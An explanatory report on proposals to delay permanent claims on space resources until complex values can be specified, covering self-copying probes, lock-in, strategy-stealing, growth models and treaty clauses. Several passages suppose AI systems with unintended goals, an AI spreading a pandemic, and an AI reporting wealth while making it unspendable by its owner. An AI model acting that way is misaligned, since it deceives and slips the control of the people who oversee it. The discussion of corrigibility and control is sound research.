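# Holding resource allocation open until complex values can be specified

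## What is being held open, and why it might matter

Most of the matter and energy that people could ever use lies in space and belongs to nobody. Proponents of holding its allocation open want governments and companies to put off permanent claims until humanity has a better idea of what it wants the resources for. Some goals are easy to specify for an AI system, but most of what people care about is hard to specify. Proponents worry that if the first to arrive can keep what they take, a share of the resources could go permanently to the easy goals before anyone has specified the harder ones.

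Suppose two groups on Earth can each send self-copying probes to the stars. The first wants the universe to contain as many copies as possible of a simple pattern, such as a particular crystal. The second wants a good civilisation out there, but its members cannot yet say what that would be. They disagree about how many people there should be, whether digital minds count, and how free citizens should be to harm themselves. The first group writes its probes' instructions in an afternoon and launches them. The second is still arguing a century later, and when its probes do leave, they find defended crystal factories at one star after another.

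A self-copying probe is a spacecraft that travels to a new star system, uses local material to build a settlement and more probes, and sends those probes on. *Space governance*, a guide from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, compares it to an acorn, which turns earth and sunlight into an oak that produces many more acorns. For a civilisation able to build such probes, launching them might take relatively little energy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, estimates that accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light, one for each galaxy it counts as reachable, would take a minimum of less than a minute of the Sun's output. That figure leaves out braking, which the philosopher Toby Ord describes as a major difficulty in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021),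 because carrying the fuel to stop makes the craft much larger and the launch much more energy-intensive.

Nobody can build a self-replicating probe today, and writers disagree about how far off one is. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) describes a collection of robots and factories that travels at perhaps 1% of the speed of light and needs a thousand years at each star before the next launch. It judged the necessary AI to be far beyond anything then available, but that objection has since weakened. *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025), published on the interstellar flight website Centauri Dreams, still places self-copying machines far beyond present ability. By contrast, *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) treats large probes as within immediate human capacity, and holds that they would keep spreading as long as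 they copied themselves faster than they failed. The date probably depends on AI. Forethought argues that AI systems able to do the work of researchers would produce a century of technical progress in less than ten years. If so, probes could arrive well before most people expect to have to think about them.

The crystal group is a caricature. More plausible first groups would be a state that wants as much territory as it can get, a company built to maximise output, a sect that counts converts, or an AI system with a goal its makers never intended. Like the crystal group, they already know what they would do with a galaxy.

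### Why some goals are easier to specify

An easily specified goal is one that people can state precisely and measure now. The crystal goal qualifies because progress can be counted, the description is short enough to check line by line, and nothing in it depends on a moral question that philosophers haven't settled.

These properties don't always occur together. "As much happiness as possible" is even shorter than a description of a crystal, but nobody can measure happiness in a computer, and the goal depends on which kinds of system can be happy at all. An exact replica of Venice would need a very long description, but a surveyor with enough time could verify it.

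Complex values, meaning what people care about in full, do badly on every count. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists some of the work that remains, including finding out what consciousness is and developing a unifying theory of morality. The essay gives humanity a 10 to 30% chance of getting through all the steps, a personal estimate with no model behind it. Digital minds would raise more questions. Forethought asks what counts as a mind's death if it can branch into several copies that then diverge. Voting is another problem, because if every running copy gets a vote, most political power goes to whoever copies fastest. The second group would need answers to questions like these, or at least a procedure it trusted for reaching them, before its blueprint was complete.

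How much detail a written goal needs also depends on who will carry it out. Someone who hires a builder needs only a sketch, because she will visit the site and ask for changes. A person's goal is specific enough when she would recognise success and can correct mistakes along the way.

Officials and judges who never met a law's drafters must be able to decide cases from its text, and where the text doesn't settle a case, somebody else fills the gap. The Outer Space Treaty, the main international agreement on space and in force since 1967, has such gaps. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) points out that it remains unclear which private uses of space resources would violate the treaty. The same essay remarks on the treaty's phrase "the Moon and other celestial bodies", which treats nearly everything in the solar system as an afterthought. National legislatures have responded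 to these gaps with laws of their own. In 2015, according to 80,000 Hours, the United States explicitly allowed its citizens and companies to hold private property rights in space, and Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates later passed their own laws.

The standard is even higher for an AI system on a distant probe. Messages take years to reach even the nearest stars. By Ord's figures, a probe that travels more than about 8 billion light years out can never get a report home, because space expands too fast for the signal to arrive. So a goal counts as specified for such a system only if the system can pursue it unsupervised, in circumstances the goal's designers never foresaw, without losing anything they cared about.

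Specifying values need not mean writing a formula. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes a dominant power that writes a constitution, possibly a very complex one, and builds an AI system that understands it and whose goal is to enforce it. The power keeps copies of the original system and reloads them to check that later versions have not drifted. If AI systems can apply a rich text the way a good judge would, the gap between simple and complex goals narrows. But the text still has to contain the right answers or a sound way of finding them, and the second group has neither.

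### Claims that last

A claim on resources is irreversible if others cannot later undo it without unacceptable losses. Mining an asteroid usually isn't irreversible in this sense, because a government can still tax the company or revoke its licence even though the ore is gone. An armed settlement around another star might be. Forethought judges that star systems appear to favour the defender, so whoever held one could defend it fairly easily. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that, with a strong enough defensive advantage, whoever got the star systems at the start could in principle keep them indefinitely, and that even if the owners later traded some or gave them away, the final distribution would depend heavily on the first. This argument relies heavily on a conjecture about warfare with machines that do not exist.

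Lock-in, the broader idea, is a state in which values, rules or holdings persist indefinitely because nobody is able and willing to change them. The word "willing" matters because, as Forethought argues in an essay, a definition that required change to be impossible would exclude a ruler who could change course at any time but never does. Forethought prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which the long-run future of some feature of the world is notably uncertain before lock-in and far fewer outcomes have a real chance afterwards. On this definition, lock-in is a matter of degree and can happen while a society still seems to be changing quickly.

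A fair objection is that nothing in human history has stayed fixed for long. Forethought answers that past rulers died and could not choose the values of the people who replaced them, whereas an AI system need not age and can copy itself exactly. That removes two of the usual causes of change, but others might remain.

An irreversible claim does not by itself lock in any particular values. The second group could send probes that take star systems and then wait for instructions. This would give it flexible influence, meaning money, power or resources that it can later use for whatever goal it settles on. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) supposes for the sake of argument that any way of gaining influence open to one set of values is open to others in proportion to their starting resources. If this holds, the second group has much less need of a pause, because it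 can race as hard as the first and do its thinking afterwards.

The alternative to racing is an agreement to wait, but each party would be tempted to break it and claim resources while the others hold back. Forethought describes the same temptation in a slowdown of AI development, where one country might break its promise and speed up, hoping to leapfrog the other before being discovered. Probes would make the problem worse, because one that has already left at 99% of the speed of light would be hard to catch.

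### Three pools of resources

"Unowned resources" covers things of very different sizes. The table compares them by power, using Ord's figures for sunlight and starlight. Power is only a rough stand-in for resources in general, but it puts everything on one scale. Humanity now uses about 12 trillion watts.

| Pool | What the figure counts | Power in watts | Step up |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Earth | Sunlight reaching the planet | 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> | More than 10,000 times present human use |
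| The rest of the solar system | The Sun's whole output | 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | About 2 billion times the sunlight reaching Earth |
| Beyond it | The Milky Way | 4 × 10<sup>37</sup> | About 100 billion times the Sun |
| Beyond it | Every galaxy that light leaving Earth now could reach | 4 × 10<sup>46</sup> | About 1 billion times the Milky Way |

The Sun emits roughly a billion times the energy that reaches Earth. The figure in the last row is 10<sup>20</sup> times the Sun's output, so almost all of what anyone could hold open consists of extrasolar resources, the matter and energy outside our solar system.

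The three pools differ politically as well as in size. Most of the first already has owners, apart from commons such as the high seas. The second would be useful to somebody fairly soon. A country or company that seized it early could turn a temporary technical lead into lasting superiority without fighting anyone, by outgrowing its rivals. Forethought cites Russia as a precedent, since it expanded its territory fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900 and still draws power from that land. Leaving this pool alone would therefore be a real sacrifice. Forethought estimates that an agreement not to seize unclaimed space resources in the near term would lower the level at which industrial growth plateaus by roughly nine orders of magnitude.

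Extrasolar resources are easier to give up because they will be of little practical use to anyone for decades at least. A ban covering only them would take little from today's claimants and still cover nearly all the resources in the table. But the pools are connected. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that control of the long-run future will most likely go to whoever dominates Earth or, failing that, the Sun's energy, with the contest for the galaxy coming last. One reader commented on the essay that growth on Earth alone might give someone a decisive lead. If either is right, the winner of an earlier contest could gain the power to ignore a rule about distant stars.

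### The five links

The case for holding resources open needs five claims to be true together.

1. **Simple goals are ready first.** Groups or AI systems with easily specified goals can act on them before anybody can state complex values well enough to do the same.
2. **Early claims last.** Latecomers cannot take back, buy back or outgrow what the first claimants hold.
3. **Waiting costs little.** The resources remain there to use after the pause, less a small loss.
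4. **A pause can be kept.** Enough claimants hold back for long enough, including those who would gain by defecting.
5. **Waiting improves the outcome.** People use the time well, perhaps in a long reflection (a proposed period in which humanity avoids irreversible steps while it works out what is valuable), and end up with better aims than they would have had.

If each claim had an 80% chance of being true and the claims were independent, the whole chain would have about a 33% chance. The claims are not independent, and most of them can be partly true, so the figure only illustrates why the case should not be judged by its most convincing claim.

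The links also differ in what happens if they fail. If the first or second is false, the pause was unnecessary, but it did little damage as long as the third is true. If the fourth is false, the pause is worse than no pause. In the opening case, the second group would keep its word and stay home while the first launched in secret, so the agreement would have cleared the way for the group it was supposed to restrain. The report tests each link below and gives the fourth the most space.

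## Whether an early start for simple goals lasts

In the opening example, the undecided group loses because it stays home until it has finished thinking. It could instead launch on the same day as the crystal group and decide later. Whether the crystal group's early start lasts depends on how well that alternative works.

Suppose two claimants begin with equal holdings and each can double them every year. If one starts five years late, the other has already doubled five times and holds 32 times as much. Both double yearly from then on, so the ratio stays at 32 to 1, and the early claimant has about 97% of the total when the unclaimed resources run out. If both start together, they split the total evenly. Now suppose the slower claimant is late only in knowing what it wants. If it gathers flexible influence from the first day while it debates ethics for five years, it still ends up with half,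 even without a ban on early claims.

How much a delay costs depends on how fast holdings grow. The table keeps the five-year delay and changes the doubling time.

| Time to double | Ratio between the claimants | Early claimant's share |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.12 to 1 | 53% |
| 5 years | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 year | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 6 months | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |

National economies have recently doubled about every 30 years, according to Tom Davidson in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). At that pace, a delay of a few years hardly matters. With self-copying machines, an undecided group could lose nearly everything by waiting, so it has to be able to grow without first deciding what it values.

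### Where the strategy-stealing assumption comes from

The strategy-stealing assumption is named after an argument about board games such as noughts and crosses, in which both players have the same moves and an extra move never hurts. The argument shows that the second player can't have a method that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move, ignore it, and then use the second player's method. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible.

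The proof needs both conditions. In chess an extra move can hurt, because in some positions every move makes things worse for the player making it. In Go, White usually receives compensation points for moving second, so the players' situations differ. Even where the proof works, it shows only that the second player has no sure win, not how the first player should play.

A contest for the stars has many players who all act at once, so the board-game proof does not apply directly. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, relied instead on Jessica Taylor's work on coalitions in games where the payoffs add up to a fixed total. In an example with a hundred equal players, one is an AI system with a goal its makers never intended, and the other 99 are groups of people who want to keep their options open. If each group can do whatever the AI system does, then by symmetry every player gets a hundredth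 of the influence, and people end up with 99%. Christiano's assumption is that this reasoning also holds for real contests for influence.

That is a big extension. *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021) notes that people often use the term without defining it. It also points out that Taylor's results are narrow, since one theorem covers a very specific type of game and the other requires a coalition of a certain size that knows the other players' strategies in advance. The post concludes that the assumption would be nearly impossible to make true in practice but can still help people think about competition.

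Christiano himself lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. People may not know how to make AI systems do what they intend. A hostile system could start a pandemic or ruin the atmosphere, which would kill humans and leave machines running. Humans also quarrel and slow down their own AI systems with safety checks. Many people care less about the distant future than a machine with a long-term goal would.

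Christiano thought that this last difference would give the machine only a one-time advantage. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, replied in the comments on Christiano's essay that even a one-time advantage could lose much of the universe's potential value. The doubling example supports this reply, since a single five-year delay produced the 97% share. Wei Dai also objected to the word "assumption", because Christiano seemed to be proposing a goal. Christiano answered that he had meant a premise for other arguments, but agreed that the research goal needed a better name. Nobody in the exchange claimed that the assumption was an established fact about competition.

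### What complex values would cost a probe

The researcher Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that having good values would barely hinder a civilisation's expansion through space. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin to expand at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians expand just as the Locusts do until they reach the most distant galaxies they can, and only then use their resources to support happy lives.

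The Eudaimonians' probes must carry extra instructions. But any probe that can build factories and launchers at each stop already needs an AI system, star charts and a library of technology, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Shulman supposed that the extra instructions might add a billionth to that data. Since data would make up little of the probe's mass, they might slow it by a trillionth. Over ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, or about four days' travel. Chance differences in the distances between stars would matter far more.

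Shulman noted that the instructions could tell the probes to obey later orders, which would travel out behind the frontier. The instructions therefore also don't have to contain a finished account of a good civilisation.

If resources were unlimited in every direction, a civilisation that spread even a trillionth slower than another would eventually be unable to expand, because the faster one would surround it and take everything beyond. The expansion of the universe prevents this by putting all but a limited region out of reach. Shulman also expected machines to keep their goals far better than animals keep their genes, because a computer can compare several copies of its instructions and correct errors.

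The figure of one trillionth is a guess about machines that nobody has designed, but the argument can tolerate a large error. If the true slowdown were a million times larger, the Eudaimonians would be about 10,000 light years behind after travelling ten billion light years, which is much less than the width of the Milky Way.

The economist Robin Hanson accepted the reasoning but said it required a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is easier than finding a human with that patience. A more sceptical reader doubted that anyone would pay for probes whose purpose was other people's happiness. The reply was that the first launches would require mobilising huge resources, and that few people would rally behind a plan to fill the universe with Locusts. So a simple goal could be a disadvantage early on, when its owner still needs money and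 allies.

Shulman compares the travel of civilisations that start at the same time with equally good technology. The comparison leaves out the possibility that faster probes launched later overtake the first ones, and it assumes that a civilisation can build machines that reliably wait for orders.

### When "keep my options open" is the hard instruction

That ability may be the weakest part of the case for racing, because developers can most easily train AI systems on targets they can measure. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, gives clicks as an example of an easy target. He calls the extra difficulty of directing AI at goodness an alignment tax.

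The resources that give flexible influence, such as money or star systems, are also easy to count, but it is much harder to tell whether the owner still controls them. An AI system that reports a trillion dollars in the owner's account may have made it impossible for anyone but the system to spend the money.

Wei Dai pressed Christiano on this point in 2019. Christiano wanted AI systems that are corrigible, meaning they respect what their users want now and let users correct them. Wei Dai thought this conflicted with winning, because a corrigible system would respect its user's mistakes and a rival with a fixed goal would take advantage of them. Humans couldn't copy the rival's strategy if it were too subtle for them to understand.

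Christiano answered that the user would give a broad instruction, to make money and leave the user in control of it, rather than to start a car company. Better still, the instruction would be to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". Wei Dai objected that Christiano's earlier writing had described much narrower tasks, such as scheduling an appointment or fixing a bug. To Wei Dai, Christiano seemed to be using narrow tasks to argue that the system was safe and broad ones to argue that it was competitive.

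Christiano replied that the narrow tasks belonged to one step of training. The system people finally used would learn from an even smarter AI system, which would know as much as any rival about which resources were worth having. It would also serve the preferences its user would hold on reflection. Wei Dai and another participant each restated this position and said they were still confused. Christiano explained what the system should do, but said much less about how a user could check that it was doing so.

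Even a partial failure could leave the undecided claimant far behind. Suppose it starts on time but has to supervise its AI systems so closely that each doubling takes 1.1 years instead of one. After 55 years it has doubled 50 times and its rival 55 times, so the rival leads by 32 to 1. A five-year delay produced the same ratio, but here the ratio keeps growing. A lasting handicap is therefore worse than a late start if growth continues for long enough.

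### Claims that settle their own use

Flexible influence is also of little use if taking a resource decides what happens to it. Suppose governments awarded each star system to whoever first built a particular kind of settlement there. The undecided group could hold a system only by building the settlement, even if it later decided it didn't want one. Similarly, people who think some planets should stay untouched can't protect a planet by sending a probe that takes it apart to make more probes.

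Owners can also give up flexibility by choice. Christiano worried that people might hand their resources to an AI system with the wrong goals because it seemed a good idea at the time, and said this case probably belonged on his list. In a later discussion, he favoured restrictions on some kinds of binding commitment that AI might make possible. He thought people could use such commitments to make a mistaken view permanent, in democracies as well as under dictators.

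Some strategies are open only to claimants who don't mind the results. For his main example, Carlsmith borrows the locusts, which might burn an entire galaxy to travel 1% faster to the next one. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy would refuse to do this. He adds that good agents may refuse to lie, cheat or cause suffering, and may have fragile human bodies to protect. Agents who reflect less might also move faster, even if they would regret their choices on reflection.

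Few of these advantages come from having an easily specified goal. A burned galaxy contains no crystals, so the crystal group has the same reason as the undecided group to keep it intact. Carlsmith points out that these two groups could agree not to waste resources, but nobody can make that agreement with locusts, because they want the waste itself. He also admits to choosing whichever rival makes the assumption fail. It would be surprising if any set of values could match every possible competitor at everything.

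As probes copy and redesign themselves, their makers must check that the new versions still have the right goal. This check is easier for the crystal group, because a crystal can be described briefly. But claimants who don't care what their successors want have the greatest advantage, because they can skip the check. If competition rewarded that indifference strongly enough, the crystal group would lose as well.

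How much an early start matters depends on whether early owners can defend what they hold. One person who commented on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that space favours the defender at about 80%, and estimated that letting locusts compete freely would lose roughly 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith had expressed surprise in the talk at how confident people are on this subject. The same commenter warned that a race to launch could penalise those who want to reflect and leave too little time to put safeguards in place everywhere. Owners can send a probe instructions on what to build after launch, but these may come too late if the probe was not designed to obey them.

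### When the leader keeps pulling away

In the doubling example a lead never grows after both claimants have started, because steady exponential growth keeps the ratio between them constant. Davidson considers what happens if larger economies grow faster. He expects this once AI systems and robots can do all human work, because a country could then spend its output on more workers, who would produce more output. His simplified model gives output at time *t* as

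Y(t) = Y<sub>0</sub> / (1 − kY<sub>0</sub>t)

where Y<sub>0</sub> is the starting output and *k* is a constant that sets the pace. In this model the growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so an economy twice the size grows twice as fast.

If two economies start with outputs of 2 and 1, and *k* is 0.01 per year, the larger one at first grows by 2% a year and the smaller by 1%. The ratio of their outputs rises from 2 at the start to 3 after 25 years, 6 after 40 and 51 after 49, when the larger economy produces nearly all of their combined output. At year 50 the formula gives the larger economy infinite output, so real growth would have to slow down before then.

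Trade complicates this because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. A country with less than half of world output therefore can't outgrow the others if they trade among themselves. Davidson puts the United States at about a quarter of world output today. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. A leader that cut off trade would lose access to foreign suppliers, but it might accept a few bad weeks or years for lasting dominance.

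Davidson takes copying more seriously. The leader has to discover new technology, while everyone else can imitate it, as China and Japan did in the twentieth century. To stop this, a government would have to block sales that its own companies wanted to make and keep out spies and hackers. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thought preventing copying would be much easier, because once AI systems replace human researchers, no human employees are left to leak the secrets. The commenter concluded that even a small nation with a head start of years, or possibly months, could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strict embargo.

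Potential allies might also hesitate for fear of being outgrown themselves. If 51 of 100 equal partners combine to outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doubts this fear would stop them, since a shared ideology or a strong government could hold the winners together.

Such a lead might still be temporary, because the leader stops growing when it reaches the limits of technology, and the others can then catch up. Claiming resources in space would preserve the lead. In Davidson's example, a country with 90% of world output takes 90% of the solar system's resources and keeps that share even after everyone has the same technology. He leaves open whether a country with 60% of output could seize more than 90% of the resources.

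In the equation, the outcome depends on an owner's size, not on how well it understands its goals. Most of the world's wealth today belongs to people and institutions whose goals are unlike the crystal group's. If they traded as a single bloc and started on time, this kind of growth would favour them, and the crystal group's share would become tiny. They could lose far more than the doubling example suggests if they split up or held back while the crystal group grew.

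### Competing while people deliberate

Christiano gives the example of Alice and Bob, who need time to work out what they want and settle their disagreements. They could agree to stop competing in the meantime, but they would have to halt economic development as well as fighting, since growth now could give one of them an advantage later. Christiano doesn't dismiss such a pause, but he thinks it is uncertain and distant enough that people probably need something else first. His main alternative is to let people think slowly while the competition continues.

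He proposes to decouple deliberation from competition, so that who is winning has no effect on what Alice and Bob conclude. A pause is the special case in which they finish deliberating before they start to compete. People can already separate the two to some extent by making money first and deciding later how to spend it, but years of competition change them. AI delegates could compete in their place. They would earn money, fight wars if necessary and keep their owners safe, then use the influence they gained as their owners directed.

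This approach requires much less trust between rivals than a pause does. If Bob secretly launches probes, Alice's delegates can respond because they have been competing all along. But Alice has to trust her own machines, and the dispute over corrigibility shows how demanding that is.

Christiano's main worry about the plan is persuasion, and he knows of no clean solution to it. Alice and Bob need to talk because each may learn from the other. But each could also use the conversation to manipulate the other, and whoever became smarter first would be better at it. That gives both a reason to rush the thinking that the plan was supposed to protect. They could deliberate separately, but then they would lose the benefit of each other's ideas, and one might have turned hostile by the time they met again.

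Bargaining power can also shift while Alice and Bob talk. At the start neither knows who will end up stronger, so both have a reason to promise the weaker party decent treatment. If their delegates compete at full speed, the winner may be obvious before Alice and Bob have agreed on anything, and the winner then has less reason to make that promise. Christiano suggests some remedies, which he calls "pretty weird". Both could avoid learning the result until they have a deal, or they could quickly agree to divide resources later, according to a careful prediction of what they would have agreed to before knowing who would win.

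Christiano's remaining doubt is that competition does some good. Alice might never want to think about her resources, Bob's community might reason so poorly that it reaches insane conclusions, and Charlie might be careless enough to build a dangerous AI system. Normally all three would lose ground to more careful people, but if decoupling worked perfectly, they would keep their full shares. Christiano would like to preserve some harmless forms of competition, such as states trying to be good places to live.

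Wei Dai thought this problem could be much larger, since people may reason as well as they do only because competition forced them to. In Wei Dai's account, modern standards of evidence came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies wanted to avoid conquest or raise their living standards. Without that pressure, standards might drift like fashions in clothing, as people adopt beliefs to show which group they belong to. Wei Dai expected bad deliberation to destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that mistakes the wisest people alive today could avoid would destroy about 10%, and harder ones another 10%.

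Christiano saw little evidence that societies get permanently worse at reasoning. Wei Dai conceded that direct evidence would be hard to find, since nobody can observe the far future, but pointed to what looked like a severe decline in recent public debate. The figures and anecdotes do little to settle the question. But the objection applies at least as strongly to a pause as to decoupling, because a pause suspends more of the competition that Wei Dai thinks keeps people honest.

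Another critic doubted that the delegates could keep their owners out of the contest. As technology changed, the delegates would meet situations in which nobody knew what the owner wanted. They would have to ask, and the owner would have to think through unfamiliar questions fast enough to keep up with the competition. Keeping owners out of the contest is easier if the delegates only need to gather general-purpose resources than if each decision about what to gather depends on moral questions the owner hasn't answered.

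Colonising space makes the timing even harder. One reader pointed out that fast expansion would carry some ships permanently out of contact, so their owners could no longer deliberate together. Humans also think slowly, and the best time to launch might come before they had finished deliberating. Christiano agreed that this was a problem, but he expected strong global coordination before anyone colonised space, and thought the world would probably abandon the rule that whoever reaches a star first may keep it.

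If he is right, laws and treaties could undo an early lead that growth alone would preserve. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) criticises the wider literature, including Christiano's 2019 essay, for paying too little attention to such institutions, which can steer societies towards disaster or away from it. Christiano's best guess, which he held with little confidence, was that AI systems would first negotiate agreements at high speed, so that some people could then take years or decades to decide what to do with their shares without losing out. Decoupling would still need an agreement about space, but that agreement would protect slow thinkers' shares without making everyone else wait.

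## The proposals: reflection periods, bans on claims, staged release and shared endowments

An agreement to protect slow thinkers' shares of space would have to settle what it forbids, how long it lasts, who can end it, and what happens to the resources in the meantime. The proposals range from a pause on nearly every irreversible step to a single clause in a space treaty. They usually give the most detail on what to forbid and the least on who could lift the ban.

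### The long reflection

The most sweeping proposal is the long reflection, which Ord and fellow philosopher William MacAskill have promoted since about 2018. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill describes a stable world, safe from catastrophe, where people debate what a good life is and which society would be best.

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) makes a period of reflection the second of three stages. Humanity would first make the risk of extinction or permanent collapse very low, then work out what kind of future to aim for, and only then start building it. Until people had thought enough, they would put off anything that might permanently fix large parts of the future, such as redesigning human biology. Before each irreversible step, they would need enough confidence in the general direction, but not a finished moral theory. Science and campaigns for justice would continue,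 and many people might take little interest in the debate.

MacAskill sketched a stricter version in a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours. He imagined perhaps ten billion people, with far better technology than today's, spending ten thousand years asking what has value and making no real move to settle other star systems. The crystal group would have to stay home until that period ended, whereas Ord's version would allow a launch as soon as people were confident about that step.

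Ord suggests a reflection period of centuries or more, while MacAskill has mentioned ten thousand years and, in another interview from 2018, perhaps a million. MacAskill defends such numbers by comparing them with how long civilisation might last. If it lasts a billion years, ten thousand years of reflection would take up 0.001 per cent of that time, and a million years would take up 0.1 per cent. These periods look less modest as political undertakings, since writing is only about 5,000 years old and no government has lasted for anything like ten thousand years.

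Neither philosopher names a body that could declare the reflection over. Majority rule could let a coalition that wanted the galaxies for itself end the reflection by outvoting everyone else, while a unanimity rule could let any group that had come to prefer the pause prolong it forever.

Both versions leave the stars unclaimed, but they are vaguer about nearby resources. MacAskill's ten billion debaters have very advanced technology, which presumably runs on a lot of energy. If they draw that energy from the solar system, somebody has to decide who gets how much. This matters because, as Davidson's growth model shows, a participant who pulled far enough ahead during the debate could ignore its result.

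### Hanson's objection and the replies to it

Robin Hanson argued against the idea in 2021 on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He argued that irreversible change is a normal part of life and usually comes from many small choices that happen to push in the same direction. Nobody decided to build the world around cars, but a few decades of separate choices by drivers, builders and town councils made the result very expensive to undo. Preventing nuclear war or a pandemic means stopping a few unusual events, but preventing every gradual change like this for centuries would mean supervising almost everything people do. Hanson thought that only a world government strong enough to suppress most competition could manage it.

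He also expected that many people who grew up during the pause, in a static world devoted to discussion, would come to see that world as the ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it in place, and the long reflection would produce the lock-in it was supposed to prevent. Other critics have called the proposal a "great stagnation" because the pause would be compulsory even though the reflection was voluntary. Wei Dai worries that people reason well only under competitive pressure. If so, the debate itself might get worse while the ban stayed in force, which would strengthen this criticism.

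One reply to Hanson is that Ord wants to postpone bold steps that could settle humanity's course, not to freeze fashion, transport or trade. Hanson's point about accumulation still applies, because a thousand years of ordinary cultural change could settle as much as one bold step. But the reply works fairly well for resource allocation, since culture on Earth can drift in any direction while the Andromeda galaxy stays unclaimed. Hanson accepted that people might slow change in a few limited areas, for a limited time, to think about especially important decisions. Interstellar claims could be one of those areas if the ban stayed narrow, although it would have to cover everyone capable of launching a probe.

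MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one possible form of a broader idea he calls viatopia, a state in which society is on track for a nearly ideal future but has not decided what that future is. He compares it to a teenager who has no career in mind but knows that a good education will keep options open. The features he lists include material abundance, very low catastrophic risk, the ability to avoid wars, and debates in which better arguments tend to win. Because viatopia involves no specific bans and has no set length, it is more useful for judging the other proposals than as an alternative to them.

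Two items on MacAskill's list are in tension. A viatopia should keep a wide variety of futures possible, but it should also be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it. Hanson's static world would be stable but would rule out most of that variety. Meeting both goals requires rules that are hard to break but fairly easy to end. The narrower proposals aim for this by limiting either the scope of the ban or its length.

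### Limits on claims, with triggers

In his August 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill proposes much less than a long reflection. He wants governments to delay large-scale mining and settlement in space and to restrict what he calls offworld resource grabs. This is a moratorium, an agreed temporary or conditional ban on claiming or using some class of resources. He offers the essay's ideas as a starting point for research and warns that many may be misguided or even harmful.

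The strictest restriction would be an outright ban on owning or using certain types or quantities of space resources. Governments could instead require approval from many countries before anyone makes a claim, or sign non-binding agreements like the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for space exploration led by the United States. The weakest form would be a widely shared norm. Each of these could apply to objects in orbit, to the rest of the solar system, or only to resources beyond it. Leading countries could act before a treaty is agreed, because a restriction that the United States adopted alone could set a precedent.

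MacAskill also suggests rules that take effect only after some trigger. Governments might agree now on restrictions that begin once AI starts to improve itself very rapidly, or once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. A conditional rule restricts nobody today. It also lets countries negotiate before they know who will be ahead when it takes effect, which is when they are most likely to agree on something fair.

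Inspectors, courts and penalties would have to exist before the 1% trigger is reached, because a space economy of that size could soon match Earth's. It would need to grow a hundredfold, which would take less than seven years if it doubled every year while Earth's stood still, and less than three and a half if it doubled every six months. Satellite television and navigation count towards most measures of the space economy, so a boom in either could set off the rule even if nobody was mining in space. Conversely, a company that built self-copying machines on an asteroid and sold nothing would barely show up in economic statistics. A trigger based on the mass or energy under a claimant's control would catch the crystal group sooner than one based on sales.

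A trigger based on AI has a different weakness. Developers would probably be the first to notice rapid self-improvement, and those with the fastest systems would have the strongest reason to deny it had begun.

### The extrasolar clause

MacAskill's narrowest proposal is a clause that negotiators could add to any new space law or treaty. It would require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system or claims to own anything there. An alternative wording would allow such travel only after someone had verified that its purpose was scientific. MacAskill thinks an advocate could get the clause adopted without much resistance, since few officials expect anyone to attempt such a journey for decades.

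That indifference is the best argument for acting early. Experts in space law rarely discuss rules for rapid expansion, presumably because they consider such expansion extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 30 years. Once a country or company is designing a probe, it will have an interest in how the rules are worded and will have lawyers to defend that interest.

Claims within the solar system are already more politically contentious. Dinner (2026), in *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation*, reports that the American president described space as a frontier for all humanity and asserted his country's right to develop and settle the solar system under US law. A ban on large claims around the Sun would directly conflict with that policy, while a clause about other stars would not obviously do so.

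The clause has no end date. It lasts until states reach an agreement, so anyone who prefers the ban can prolong it by refusing to agree. It also doesn't specify what sort of agreement would count. A treaty between two countries is international, so the United States and China might regard a deal between themselves as sufficient. If the clause required every state's consent, one small country could delay the settlement of the galaxy. Negotiators would have to choose a requirement in between. Leaving it out of an early text would make the text easier to pass but would also invite abuse.

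The clause would not stop the crystal group from claiming most of the Sun's energy first. The group might then be powerful enough to write the international agreement itself.

### Rules that expire

Because nobody yet knows how people should use space, MacAskill wants new laws and institutions to end after a set period unless legislators renew them. The period could be 20 years, or it could be measured by how much computation AI systems have performed, so that it tracks the pace of thought. As a precedent, he cites Thomas Jefferson, who argued in a letter to James Madison that each generation should govern itself and that every constitution and law therefore expires naturally after 19 years.

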